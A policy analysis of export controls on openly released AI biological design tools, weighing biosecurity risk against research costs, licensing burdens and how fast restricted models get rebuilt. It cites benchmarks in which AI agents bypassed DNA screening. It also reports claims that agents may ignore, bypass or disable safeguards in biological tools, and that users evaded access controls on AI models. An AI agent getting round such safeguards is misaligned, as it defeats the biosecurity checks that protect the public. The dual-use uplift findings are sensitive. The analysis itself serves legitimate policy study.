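Software can produce designs much faster than people can test them. WBHM described an earlier experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning but withheld the structures. They did not make any of the molecules, so no one knows how many of the new ones would be as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make.

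A weapons maker who has made and tested a biological design must still produce enough of the agent and find a way to deliver it. In 2023 Moulange and colleagues described both steps as significant technical difficulties. The Congressional Research Service adds that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may not present any real biosecurity risk.

That is a good argument against treating every alarming prediction as a threat, but some designs do work, as 16 of the phage genomes did. A tool can also help without producing a finished design. If it lets a skilled team test 50 candidates instead of 5,000, it saves them months of work even if most of the 50 fail.

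The best evidence on the difficulty of laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of chatbots that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on parts of a virology procedure in a real laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, access to chatbots did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, but it modestly improved their intermediate progress.

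The trial did not test biological design tools, so it cannot show how much a protein generator would help anyone. It does suggest that novices would struggle to use a good design. With 153 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the chatbots it tested are now more than a year old. According to a later analysis cited in the review, the barrier of hands-on skill is overstated, and newer models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure. A novice could still fail with accurate guidance, but the analysis weakens any claim that the 2026 result still holds.

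Chatbots help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Another 2026 study cited in the review tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks. Those with a chatbot were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. Both results measure knowledge and analysis, and neither involved making anything.

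### States, skilled groups and novices

The danger that open release adds is the difference between the harm people can do with a public tool and the harm they could have done if its developer had kept it closed. That difference depends heavily on who is using the tool.

States have the laboratories to make use of a good design, and Moulange and colleagues expected the first misuse to come from well-resourced and competent actors, such as those in state weapons programmes. But states also need public downloads least, because a government that can run a secret weapons programme can probably train a model that costs a university $10,000 to train. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states may gain relatively less than others because their abilities are already high, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

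There is evidence that states are interested in using AI for risky biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two cases, researchers sought help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic linked "significant dual-use research efforts" to state actors of concern, who it said routinely evade its access controls.

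The cases involved a chatbot, not a design tool, and may not have involved weapons work. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described the people as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. But the cases suggest that some researchers with state connections are willing to get around a block to use outside AI.

Skilled groups outside government probably gain the most from open release itself. A small team might have a trained microbiologist and access to a laboratory but no one who can build a protein model. With open release, it could download a model for free and use it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, organised groups can also pool skills and equipment to turn information into practical ability. The published studies do not show how many such groups want a biological weapon, and this is probably the largest uncertainty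 in the argument.

Keeping a tool behind managed access would protect less against an insider at a legitimate laboratory than against an outsider, because the insider may pass any check on users.

Novices gain the least from a design tool on its own, because someone who cannot grow a virus has little use for a prediction about which of its mutations matter. A September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, described by Bettelheim and Owens, seems to conflict with this. Of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years, and they saw lower barriers for less-skilled people and states as the main threat. But these are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern AI in general, including chatbots.

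### AI agents that run the tools

Many design tools are hard to use because a user may have to install software, format data, write scripts and interpret technical results. AI agents, which are chatbots that can plan a task and operate other software, now do much of this work. NTI notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can turn a researcher's general instructions into working analyses with biological tools.

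Researchers have only recently begun to test language models and biological models together. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which gives AI agents protein engineering tasks involving viruses that infect humans, notes that earlier risk assessments mostly examined chatbots and biological models separately. Tools that seemed safe because few people could run them may need to be reassessed.

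*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer tasks that normally need both biological and software skills: one was writing code for a laboratory robot, another was designing pieces of DNA for assembly, and the third involved getting past DNA screening. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge and established protocols, and less well on a task that required new reasoning. In three laboratory experiments, a robot following an agent's code correctly assembled the intended DNA. That brings agents closer to physical work, but assembling DNA with a robot is much easier than producing a weapon.

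*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) comes closest to measuring what biological tools add. Its researchers asked language models to propose mutations and scored the biosecurity risk of the answers. The average risk score across all the models was 0.359 when they answered once without tools and about a third higher, at 0.475, when they could use tools over several rounds.

Some of the increase may have come from the extra rounds instead of the tools, because the comparison changed both at once. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, finished very slightly below their starting scores even with the tools. When the tools did not measure the property the models were trying to improve, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost about 0.2 points because they relied too heavily on irrelevant results. A novice might be less likely than an expert to notice such a mistake. All the work was done on computers,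 so a higher score does not mean that any of the mutations would have the predicted effect.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an association of leading AI companies, cites RAND tests in which agents could already select and operate biological tools. It warns that agents may help non-experts use existing abilities and help experts develop more advanced threats. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a biological tool will not be enough alone, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

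The companies that run the leading agents can refuse dangerous requests, which gives them some control over how people use even a fully public design tool. They have no such control over an open-weight agent running on the user's own computer. The Frontier Model Forum raises this concern too, though its members sell closed models and so have a commercial interest in the comparison.

Better agents also make older tools more useful. A laboratory that released a tool in 2023 may have been right that only specialists could operate it at the time, but an agent can now operate some tools from that period for a beginner.

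## What would restricting publication cost?

Restricting the open release of biological design tools would probably slow basic research, but how much depends heavily on which tools a rule covers. The best measurements concern AlphaFold2, the structure predictor that Google DeepMind released in 2021. The claims of harm to small laboratories and to safety testing are mostly predictions by people who know the rules well but have little data on their effects. A control could also worsen an old dispute about the Biological Weapons Convention.

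A restricted tool still has some value because vetted users can work with it. The losses are the work that excluded people would have done with the tool and the time that vetted users spend getting permission.

### What researchers gain from open tools

Moulange and colleagues point out that open code and weights let other scientists reproduce and verify a developer's results. Open weights also let outside researchers test a safeguard in Evo 2, whose developers had left some data out of its training. If the model had been closed, only testers chosen by its developers could have checked whether this worked.

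Open release also lets laboratories adapt existing models instead of training their own. A group with good data on one family of enzymes, for example, can fine-tune a protein language model on that data. About a fifth of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey were fine-tuned from existing ones. Some of their developers could have trained a model from scratch, so a restriction would not have prevented all of this work.

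People who defend against biological attacks use open tools too. The team that found gaps in DNA screening did so with open-source design software. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy for the FBI, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that AI's contribution to solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. Managed access would preserve this benefit better than most, since DNA suppliers and biosecurity institutes are easy to identify and could pass a check on users. Researchers with no record in biosecurity would find it harder to get access, even if they had a good idea for a defence.

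### What changed after AlphaFold2

Before AlphaFold2, determining a protein's shape required experiments that could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated this release as a natural experiment. They studied about 570,000 proteins from a curated database, of which only 8% already had a structure from experiments. The predictions added little for those proteins, but were often the first structural information anyone had for the rest. They compared the amount of research published on the two groups before and after the release.

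Research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins that had one. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper, reports a difference of more than 35% by 2024. The new papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that its predictions caused the change. But these figures are relative, and some of the rise may come from scientists who switched from one protein to another, so biology research as a whole did not necessarily grow by 16%.

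The benefit had not visibly reached drug development. Hill and Stein looked at published experiments that test whether potential drugs bind to particular proteins, and found no shift in the first three years towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The data are noisy, and drug companies often keep such experiments private, but the claim that restricting a tool like this would deprive patients of medicines is still a forecast.

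Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found larger effects on some outcomes. They analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and compared work that built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biology. Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted new experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to it. Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more, similar to the effect of other leading advances in the field.

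But Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total number of structures scientists determined by experiment. Both findings could be right if the researchers who adopted AlphaFold2 were a minority, or if they were already unusually productive. Hill and Stein cite other work showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for this by matching researchers with similar earlier records, but their results are still associations. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out their study, discloses that Google DeepMind supported it.

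The figures for reach also need careful reading. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson linked 550,000 publications and almost 2 million researchers to AlphaFold2, but they included indirect links, in which a paper cites another paper that cites AlphaFold2. Google DeepMind (2025) reports just over 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold directly.

The researchers have suggested two reasons why there was no large boost to innovation further downstream. Five years may be too short for one to appear, and AlphaFold2 covers only a narrow part of drug development. If five years is too short, the studies so far understate the loss a restriction would have caused.

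Neither study separates the effect of the tool from the effect of its predictions. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code and worked with a European institute on a free database that now holds more than 200 million predicted structures. The increase that Hill and Stein measured began with the predictions. A government that required a licence for the model but not for the database might therefore have kept much of the benefit. This compromise would not work for a protein generator, because each user asks for a different protein and no database could hold all the designs in advance.

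A narrow control would probably exempt general structure predictors such as AlphaFold2, in which case the AlphaFold2 figures would be of little use in estimating how much research it would hinder. Those figures don't cover the contributions of the eight fully open tools that RAND rated as high concern. These tools could be unusually valuable for such a small group. Several of them worried RAND because they can predict immune escape, and vaccine makers need those predictions to keep vaccines up to date.

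### What a licence would require of a small laboratory

Suppose a government added models that predict immune escape in certain viruses to its export control list, and removed the public-domain exemption for them. A university laboratory with one professor, one programmer and five students has built a model that may be covered, and wants to post it online.

The laboratory must first work out whether the model is on the list. Just Security reports that experts typically need hours to decide whether information is controlled, because they must compare technical details with the wording of the rules. A model would probably take longer, since its abilities are not written down anywhere. Large universities usually have staff who handle export questions, but a start-up may have to pay a lawyer. Moulange and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulation could stifle innovation among such developers,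 who lack the money and expertise of large technology companies. Their prediction is reasonable, but they did not estimate the cost.

If the model is on the list, the laboratory has to apply and wait. Bloomfield and colleagues write that an initial American authorisation can take a month or more. Their estimate is for transfers to particular foreign people. There is no comparable figure for posting a model, because American law does not require a licence for that. A month would be a small delay for a laboratory that applied while its paper was in peer review. It would matter more to one that posts its work before review, or that updates its model every few weeks and needs a new decision each time. American agencies can also issue authorisations that last several years, but these cover named foreign recipients, so the laboratory could use one to work with a partner in Brazil but not to post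 the model for public download.

The Dutch government approved Ron Fouchier's flu paper in three days, but ministers had already been dealing with the case for weeks, and an American board had done much of the scientific assessment. An unknown laboratory with an unfamiliar model could not count on such a quick decision.

The effect on foreign students in the United States would depend on whether the new rule kept the exemption for fundamental research, which lets them work on an unpublished model that the laboratory intends to publish. If it did, the laboratory would need only one licence, at the end of the project. Without the exemption, it could need a deemed export licence before some of those students could see or work on the model's source code. Refusing permission to publish might have a similar effect, because a model that has to stay restricted may no longer count as fundamental research.

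Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic required licences even for the company's own foreign staff, which gives some idea of how a rule based on nationality can affect a workplace. Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The firm adds that, on a broad reading of the original order, other companies might need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. An emergency order to a large company is a poor guide to routine licensing, but a laboratory with several foreign students would have reason to worry about a similar rule.

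Universities already run controlled projects under technology control plans. According to Just Security, such a plan for an AI developer would include logs of who uses a model, checks on staff, physical and digital security, training, and regular audits. Research universities and national laboratories have used these plans successfully, so large institutions can bear the burden. The same tasks would take a much larger share of a seven-person group's working time. They also fit badly with a field in which researchers expect to share unfinished work.

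The penalties could make researchers more cautious than the rules require. Fouchier risked prison if he published without a licence, and in the United States an honest mistake about a student's citizenship could create civil liability. Some researchers might avoid listed viruses or choose colleagues whose citizenship would not trigger a licence requirement. These effects would be hard to measure, because nobody records the projects that researchers decide not to start.

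Australia shows how difficult it is to judge such warnings in advance. In November 2023 its government published a draft law with new offences for sharing listed technologies, including with foreign nationals inside the country. The Australian Academy of Science warned that the rules could jeopardise international collaboration (Research Professional News, *Australian Department of Defence proposal would increase penalties for sharing sensitive research*). Parliament passed the new offences in 2024, but on 1 September that year the exception for research expanded from basic research alone to both basic and applied research (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). This matters for design tools because many of them probably count as applied research. The Academy's warning concerned the draft, so it is not a good estimate of the final law's effects on research.

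### How export controls get in the way of safety tests

Bloomfield and colleagues argue in detail that export controls already hinder biosecurity, focusing on the testing of general-purpose AI models, such as chatbots, before release. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models had often shown greater biological expertise than human experts. Developers hire specialists to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon and how easily a user could get around its safeguards.

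A good test may produce controlled information, because the questions, the model's answers and the final report could all contain unpublished technical details about a listed pathogen or toxin. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals, and under American law showing them such details is an export even if they work in San Francisco. A licence can take longer than the few weeks a developer may want to spend on testing. The developer can delay the model, use only American testers and accept a worse test, or go ahead without a licence and risk breaking the law.

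In one of their examples, an American tester in Washington emails test results to a coworker in Palo Alto, California, who is a British citizen. If the results contain controlled information, the email counts as an export to the United Kingdom. Whether it needs a licence depends on which of two sets of rules applies.

The EAR, which cover dual-use information, are fairly lenient about sharing it with foreign specialists. Certain biological technologies can go to nationals of Australia Group countries, such as the United Kingdom, without a licence. Another exception covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation, and these might include a government institute that tests AI models. The developer would usually need a licence to share with specialists from most other countries.

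The rules for military items, the ITAR, are much stricter. They cover information about biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military use, and almost any transfer of it to a foreign person needs the State Department's approval. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have exemptions, but these don't cover biological agents. So the email to the British coworker, which could be sent without a licence under the EAR, would need one under the ITAR.

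Most of the examples that Bloomfield and colleagues give involve Canadians, Britons or other Europeans, who can often receive biological information freely under the EAR. This weakens part of the argument, which is strongest for tests that touch on military agents and for experts from outside the Australia Group. The argument is also strong when a tester cannot tell in advance which rules a model's answers will fall under, because the safe course is then to prepare for the stricter ones.

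Confidential test results do not qualify for the exemptions for public information. A company could remove the need for a license under the EAR by publishing the results, but if they describe how a model helped someone plan a weapon, publishing them might be the most harmful option.

American testers may also worry about breaking the EAR's ban on US persons' support for biological weapons work. Bloomfield and colleagues think that testing a model in good faith should not count as such support, and they are surely right about the rule's purpose. But BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote, and a scientist who gets a model to describe part of a weapons project might reasonably want written confirmation.

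At least one large developer has complained officially about export licensing. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have the Commerce and State Departments either grant general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work, or confirm that companies do not need them (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI could then test its models with "vetted personnel" without applying for individual licences.

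The letter shows that the problem is real enough for a company to raise it with the government. But it is a single request in an eleven-page document mostly about energy and industry, and the company would benefit from lighter rules. The letter gives no example of a test that OpenAI delayed or abandoned, and neither do Bloomfield and colleagues. Their account of the law is credible because Khawam used to work on export controls as a State Department lawyer, but how often a licence has spoiled a test is unknown.

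Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that export controls can encourage testing. A developer that could be liable if its public model reveals controlled information has a reason to check what the model can reveal before releasing it. They want to keep this incentive while removing the obstacles that the controls create for testing. They ask both departments for clear guidance, faster reviews and narrow exceptions that would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists. Those organisations might have to screen their staff, keep records and accept audits.

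For openly released design tools, the balance looks worse. A laboratory that posts a tool's weights has little reason to fear liability for the answers users later generate, and so has little incentive under export law to test the tool. But if it tests the tool and keeps alarming results private, those results may be controlled, and it may need a licence to discuss them with a foreign expert. Adding design tools to the control list without an exception for testing could make this worse, because the expert might then need a licence to handle an unpublished tool as well as to read the results.

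### The dispute over Article X

Some developing states object to the Australia Group's controls on principle, citing Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives parties a right to take part in peaceful exchange. Critics argue that a country that has given up biological weapons by joining the treaty should not have to ask a self-selected group of mostly richer countries for fermenters or knowledge. The group also works in private, and some outsiders see it as a kind of cartel.

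Brockmann traces the argument back to negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was agreed after the Australia Group had begun its work. Non-aligned states said that the new treaty's article on economic development would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. After the group extended its controls to biology in 1991, they became a major dispute in talks on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Relations improved in the early 2000s, and Resolution 1540 led many more states to accept export controls. But parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still argue about the controls when they discuss how to carry out Article X.

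The dispute has returned to the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. None of the Australia Group's 42 participating countries voted for any of them. India abstained every time, while Argentina abstained twice and then voted against the third. Kazakhstan, the only country that has formally promised to follow the group's guidelines without being a member, voted for all three.

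These votes are an imprecise record of political opposition. Brockmann thinks the resolutions attracted states with a range of complaints, including about sanctions and particular licensing decisions, and also reflect the rivalry between China and the United States. The votes do not show how much peaceful research the group's controls have prevented.

The Australia Group replies that its controls carry out Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans helping anyone acquire biological weapons. In its guidelines, the group also promises not to impede trade or cooperation "that could not contribute to" chemical or biological weapons activities or terrorism. It has a standing offer under Article X to help countries write and maintain their own export control laws.

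The reference to Article III is the best part of this reply, because Article X protects exchange for peaceful purposes, and a government cannot know whether a purpose is peaceful without some way of checking. The promise in the guidelines is less reassuring than it sounds. Almost any dual-use item could contribute to a weapon, including a protein generator, so the promise would not clearly protect one. The offer of legal help is also unlikely to satisfy critics who want access to technology, since it would help them restrict that access.

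Open design tools have largely not been part of this dispute because the public-domain exemption applies to everyone. A laboratory in Nairobi can download the same model as one in Boston, at the same price. If Australia Group participants removed the exemption for some tools, they would restrict knowledge that scientists in poorer countries now receive for free. Those scientists are among the least able to pay for a replacement.

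The way governments license such tools could add to the resentment. The American control on software for DNA synthesizers waived the licence mostly for Australia Group countries. A similar rule for design tools would be convenient for most of the group's researchers, but it would divide the treaty's members as the critics describe.

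## Would a control keep the tools from those it targets?

Export controls on open releases would probably delay most of the people they target by months, not years. Many design tools are cheap to rebuild, and China, one of the two largest producers of these tools, does not belong to the Australia Group. After Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code in 2024, other developers released substitutes four to six months later. A control could delay people for longer if the tool depends on scarce data. It could not recover copies already downloaded, and it would do little to stop someone from misusing a tool in the country that produced it.

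### How cheaply a tool can be rebuilt

Moulange and colleagues put the cost of training RoseTTAFold at about $10,000, based on at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations at Google Cloud's 2023 prices. They noted that newer chips might do the same work for less.

Some other protein models took more computing to train, but a well-funded laboratory could still afford them. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on training protein language models efficiently, lists 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> training operations for AMPLIFY-120M and 6.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> for ProtBERT. At the price per operation that Moulange and colleagues used, those runs would cost about $43,000 and $160,000.

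The largest biological models are much more expensive. In Epoch AI's survey, the reported training runs ranged from 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about a day on one chip, to 10<sup>24</sup>, which would cost in the high millions of dollars. *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) reports that the developers of China's xTrimoPGLM, one of the largest models and a protein language model, used 96 DGX-A100 machines for about 150 days. Each machine contains eight chips, so the run took roughly 2.8 million chip-hours. A government or a large company could afford that, but a terrorist cell almost certainly could not.

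Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the largest protein language models was growing about 3.7-fold a year, and the computing used to train specialised models such as AlphaFold about 2.2-fold, though both estimates have wide margins of error. If this growth continues, fewer groups will be able to rebuild the newest general models from scratch.

But a copier can usually spend less than the original developer, who had to find out what works. Many copiers can also fine-tune an open model instead of training one from scratch. Cost is therefore a serious barrier only for the largest models, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. Epoch AI concluded that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power, which may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

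### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed out of reach

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. *Nature* published the paper describing it online on 8 May 2024. The paper came with extensive pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run directly (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*). Google DeepMind also offered free access to a server for non-commercial use, but outsiders received neither the code nor the weights.

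DeepMind wanted to give researchers access to AlphaFold3 while protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using the model to develop drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the work, and DeepMind soon promised to release an open-source version within six months.

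Although no export rule was involved, DeepMind had withheld what a licensing office probably would if it approved a paper but refused the model's release. The episode therefore gives some idea of how long such a refusal would keep the capability from outsiders.

| Release | Date | Days after the paper | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | 9 September 2024 | 124 | Weights and the code to run them |
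| Protenix, from the Chinese company ByteDance | 8 November 2024 | 184 | A reproduction that users could train themselves |
| AlphaFold 3's own code | 11 November 2024 | 187 | Code, with weights for approved academics |
| Boltz-1, from MIT | 19 November 2024 | 195 | Code, weights and training data, including for commercial use |

The first date comes from Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024). According to an abstract on PREreview, the company at first limited the downloadable version to non-commercial use. The date for Protenix is when ByteDance created the model's online repository, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, so the public release may have come slightly later. Goddard told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024) that DeepMind took two or three days to approve a request for the weights. The date for Boltz-1 is that of its preprint. The Chinese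 company Baidu also released a model of this kind, HelixFold3, in August, less than four months after the paper.

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) describe in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* how the MIT team began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the description in its supplementary material. DeepMind's code had been public for only eight days when their preprint appeared, so it can't have helped them much. They report that training Boltz-1 took about a quarter as much computing as training AlphaFold 3. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1*, the team's funders included a Pentagon programme for finding medical countermeasures to new threats, and the US Department of Energy helped with computing. A government that restricted one tool could easily have helped to pay for its substitute.

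The substitutes did not match AlphaFold 3 in every respect. The MIT team found that Boltz-1 matched Chai-1 and inferred that it also matched AlphaFold 3. But a later paper, *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, reports that even Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. The gap was widest in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. In one benchmark described in *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9% of these cases, well ahead of the other models.

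By August 2026 that advantage may have gone too. Tamarind Bio, a company that provides access to such tools, lists a second version of Protenix in its catalogue, *Structure Prediction*, as better than AlphaFold 3, with major gains on antibodies. This is a vendor's claim and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, the delay was about half a year for many ordinary uses and up to about two years for the hardest one. Meanwhile, open models had gained abilities of their own. *Boltz-2* also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which matters a great deal in drug design.

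AlphaFold 3 may be a poor guide to tools that predict the traits of a particular virus. Drug companies badly wanted an open version, so several capable teams competed to build one. A specialised virus model would attract fewer imitators, so a substitute might take longer to appear, although such models are often smaller than AlphaFold 3 and cheaper to rebuild. DeepMind's paper also included detailed pseudocode, which saved the imitators a lot of work. Officials could have slowed copying by holding back the paper as well as the model, but that would have restricted scientific publication, as the Dutch government tried to do with Ron Fouchier's flu research.

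The estimated delay is similar for general-purpose AI, although the comparison is loose. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). AI agents could shorten such delays in biology. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from published papers, benchmark data and open-source software.

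DeepMind kept its weights restricted. In November 2026, *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how the model behaves on different chips, still described them as available only from DeepMind. Such restrictions can fail. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, notes reports that unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although the company had offered it only to vetted partners. But a weapons maker would not need to break into a restricted model if they could download a good substitute.

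### Tools from outside the Australia Group

A control agreed in the Australia Group would bind developers only in countries that put it into law. The United States and China produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, followed by the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Of these countries, only China is outside the group, so its agreement would strengthen a control more than that of any other nonparticipant.

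The smaller producers still matter because one release makes a tool public everywhere. The 57 leading tools in RAND's index came from 24 countries, according to Zakaria. Moulange and colleagues warn that when development is this dispersed, many countries may have to align their laws to keep developers from working wherever the rules are weakest.

Chinese groups have built structure predictors for years. *HelixFold* (2022) describes Baidu's version of AlphaFold2, which appeared about a year after the original. ByteDance followed Protenix with another predictor, described in *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and developed with interns from Peking University and ShanghaiTech University. In *DCFold* (2026), a team with funding from China's national science foundation and a Tsinghua University institute promised to release the weights and code for a faster structure model.

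These examples show that Chinese developers can replace a general Western tool, but structure predictors are not the main concern. RAND keeps the names of its 13 high-concern tools private, so outsiders cannot tell how many come from China or from other countries outside the Australia Group. RAND plans an observatory that could help answer this by identifying geographic clusters of tools that need scrutiny, but it intends to reserve the more detailed assessments for trusted government users. If almost all the dangerous tools came from Australia Group participants, a joint control would be more effective than the figures for the whole field suggest.

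Of the models for which Epoch AI knew the developers' organisations, 29% involved organisations from more than one country. A licence requirement could stop an American laboratory from sending a listed model to a Chinese partner, but it could not stop the partner from training a similar model in Shanghai on public data and posting it there.

Controls on advanced chips are unlikely to close this gap. Teran judges that American hardware restrictions have had limited effect on the pace of AI development abroad, and most biological models need far less hardware than a leading chatbot. China might restrict its own open releases, but according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), its government has not decided how to balance openness against security.

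A control that covered only Western developers might also change which tools researchers use. Hedlin argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight general models, because otherwise it will leave the field to China. The same could happen in biology if scientists who cannot download a Western tool adopt a Chinese one and build on it. Whether that would make misuse easier depends on the safeguards in each tool, and few developers anywhere include safeguards.

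### Copies already downloaded and users at home

A new control would come too late for tools that are already public. The University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, a protein generator, as open-source software in December 2025. According to Teran, it is about ten times faster than its predecessor and combines abilities that used to require separate models. American officials could ask a US website to remove the files, but they could not make a laboratory in another country delete its copy. Anyone with a copy could also post it again.

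The benefit of a control therefore depends on how much better the next tools will be. Experts interviewed for Teran's scan saw recent progress as continued refinement, not a fundamental shift. If that continues, a weapons maker denied the newest version could get much of the same help from an older one. But most of the leading tools in RAND's index were new when the analysts studied them. At that pace, today's public tools could soon be well behind the best, and a control on new releases would gradually become more important.

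Export law also does little to prevent domestic misuse. If a laboratory in Boston gives a listed model to an American citizen in Ohio, it has not exported anything. The deemed export rule applies only to foreign persons.

An export licence requirement would not prevent attackers from obtaining a tool made in their own country. This is a serious weakness, because several well-known biological attacks by individuals or groups were domestic. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

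In practice, a control would also restrict some domestic users. A laboratory that could not post a model worldwide would have difficulty posting it for Americans alone, so it might withhold the model from everyone or check each person's nationality. Nationality is a poor guide to intent, because a malicious American would pass the check and a vaccine researcher from Brazil might have to wait for a licence.

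### What a delay could achieve

Supporters of a control can accept most of these limits and still argue that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. The team that found gaps in DNA screening needed ten months to arrange a fix before publishing. A delay of four to six months would have covered about half of that time, and three years would have been more than enough. A delay helps much less if nobody has a defence to prepare, or if the defenders cannot get the tool either.

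Export controls can usually do no more than delay a determined country. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that American restrictions on semiconductors can slow China's progress but cannot secure a lasting lead. Design tools are probably harder to control than semiconductors, because a chipmaker needs factories and very specialised machines, while someone copying a design tool may need only a paper, public data and rented computing time.

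Scarce data could make the delay much longer. Isomorphic Labs has announced a drug design system with substantial gains that it attributes to proprietary data and methods, and Teran expects private data to widen the gap between open and closed tools. Someone copying a model trained on thousands of unpublished laboratory measurements would have to repeat those measurements in a laboratory, so renting chips would not be enough.

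However, companies with valuable private data are already the least likely to release their models openly. A control would mainly restrict universities, which often use public databases or publish their own data. Developers had shared the training data for 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND similarly noted that drug companies already restrict much of their data and tools, and that open tools, including those from academia, are more concerning.

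Scarce data therefore strengthens the case for control mainly when an academic laboratory wants to post a model trained on its own measurements of a dangerous pathogen. Withholding the weights might delay copying for years if the laboratory has kept the measurements private, but if it has published them, the delay would mostly be the time it takes to train a new model.

A restriction can also work by being inconvenient. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from ASBMB, an American society of biochemists, compares publishing a method without the trained model to giving someone a recipe instead of a cake. Other scientists could still rebuild the model and check it, at some expense, but "bad actors" could not reproduce it quickly. Because the article calls for more openness, its argument suggests that many scientists would accept some inconvenience.

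A control would most hinder a group that can grow microbes but cannot train a model. It would have little effect on a state, which can hire people to train one. Even the weaker group would be hindered only until someone else posts a trained substitute. As AI agents improve, they may also make training easier for people who have never done it.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the length of the delay and the share of attackers stopped affect the result:

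net gain = T(a·s·L − C) − F

Here *T* is the number of years until a substitute becomes available, and *a* is the yearly chance that the tool leads to an attack. *s* is the share of those attackers whom the control would stop, and *L* is the loss from an attack. *C* is the yearly cost to research, and *F* is the one-off cost of setting up the control.

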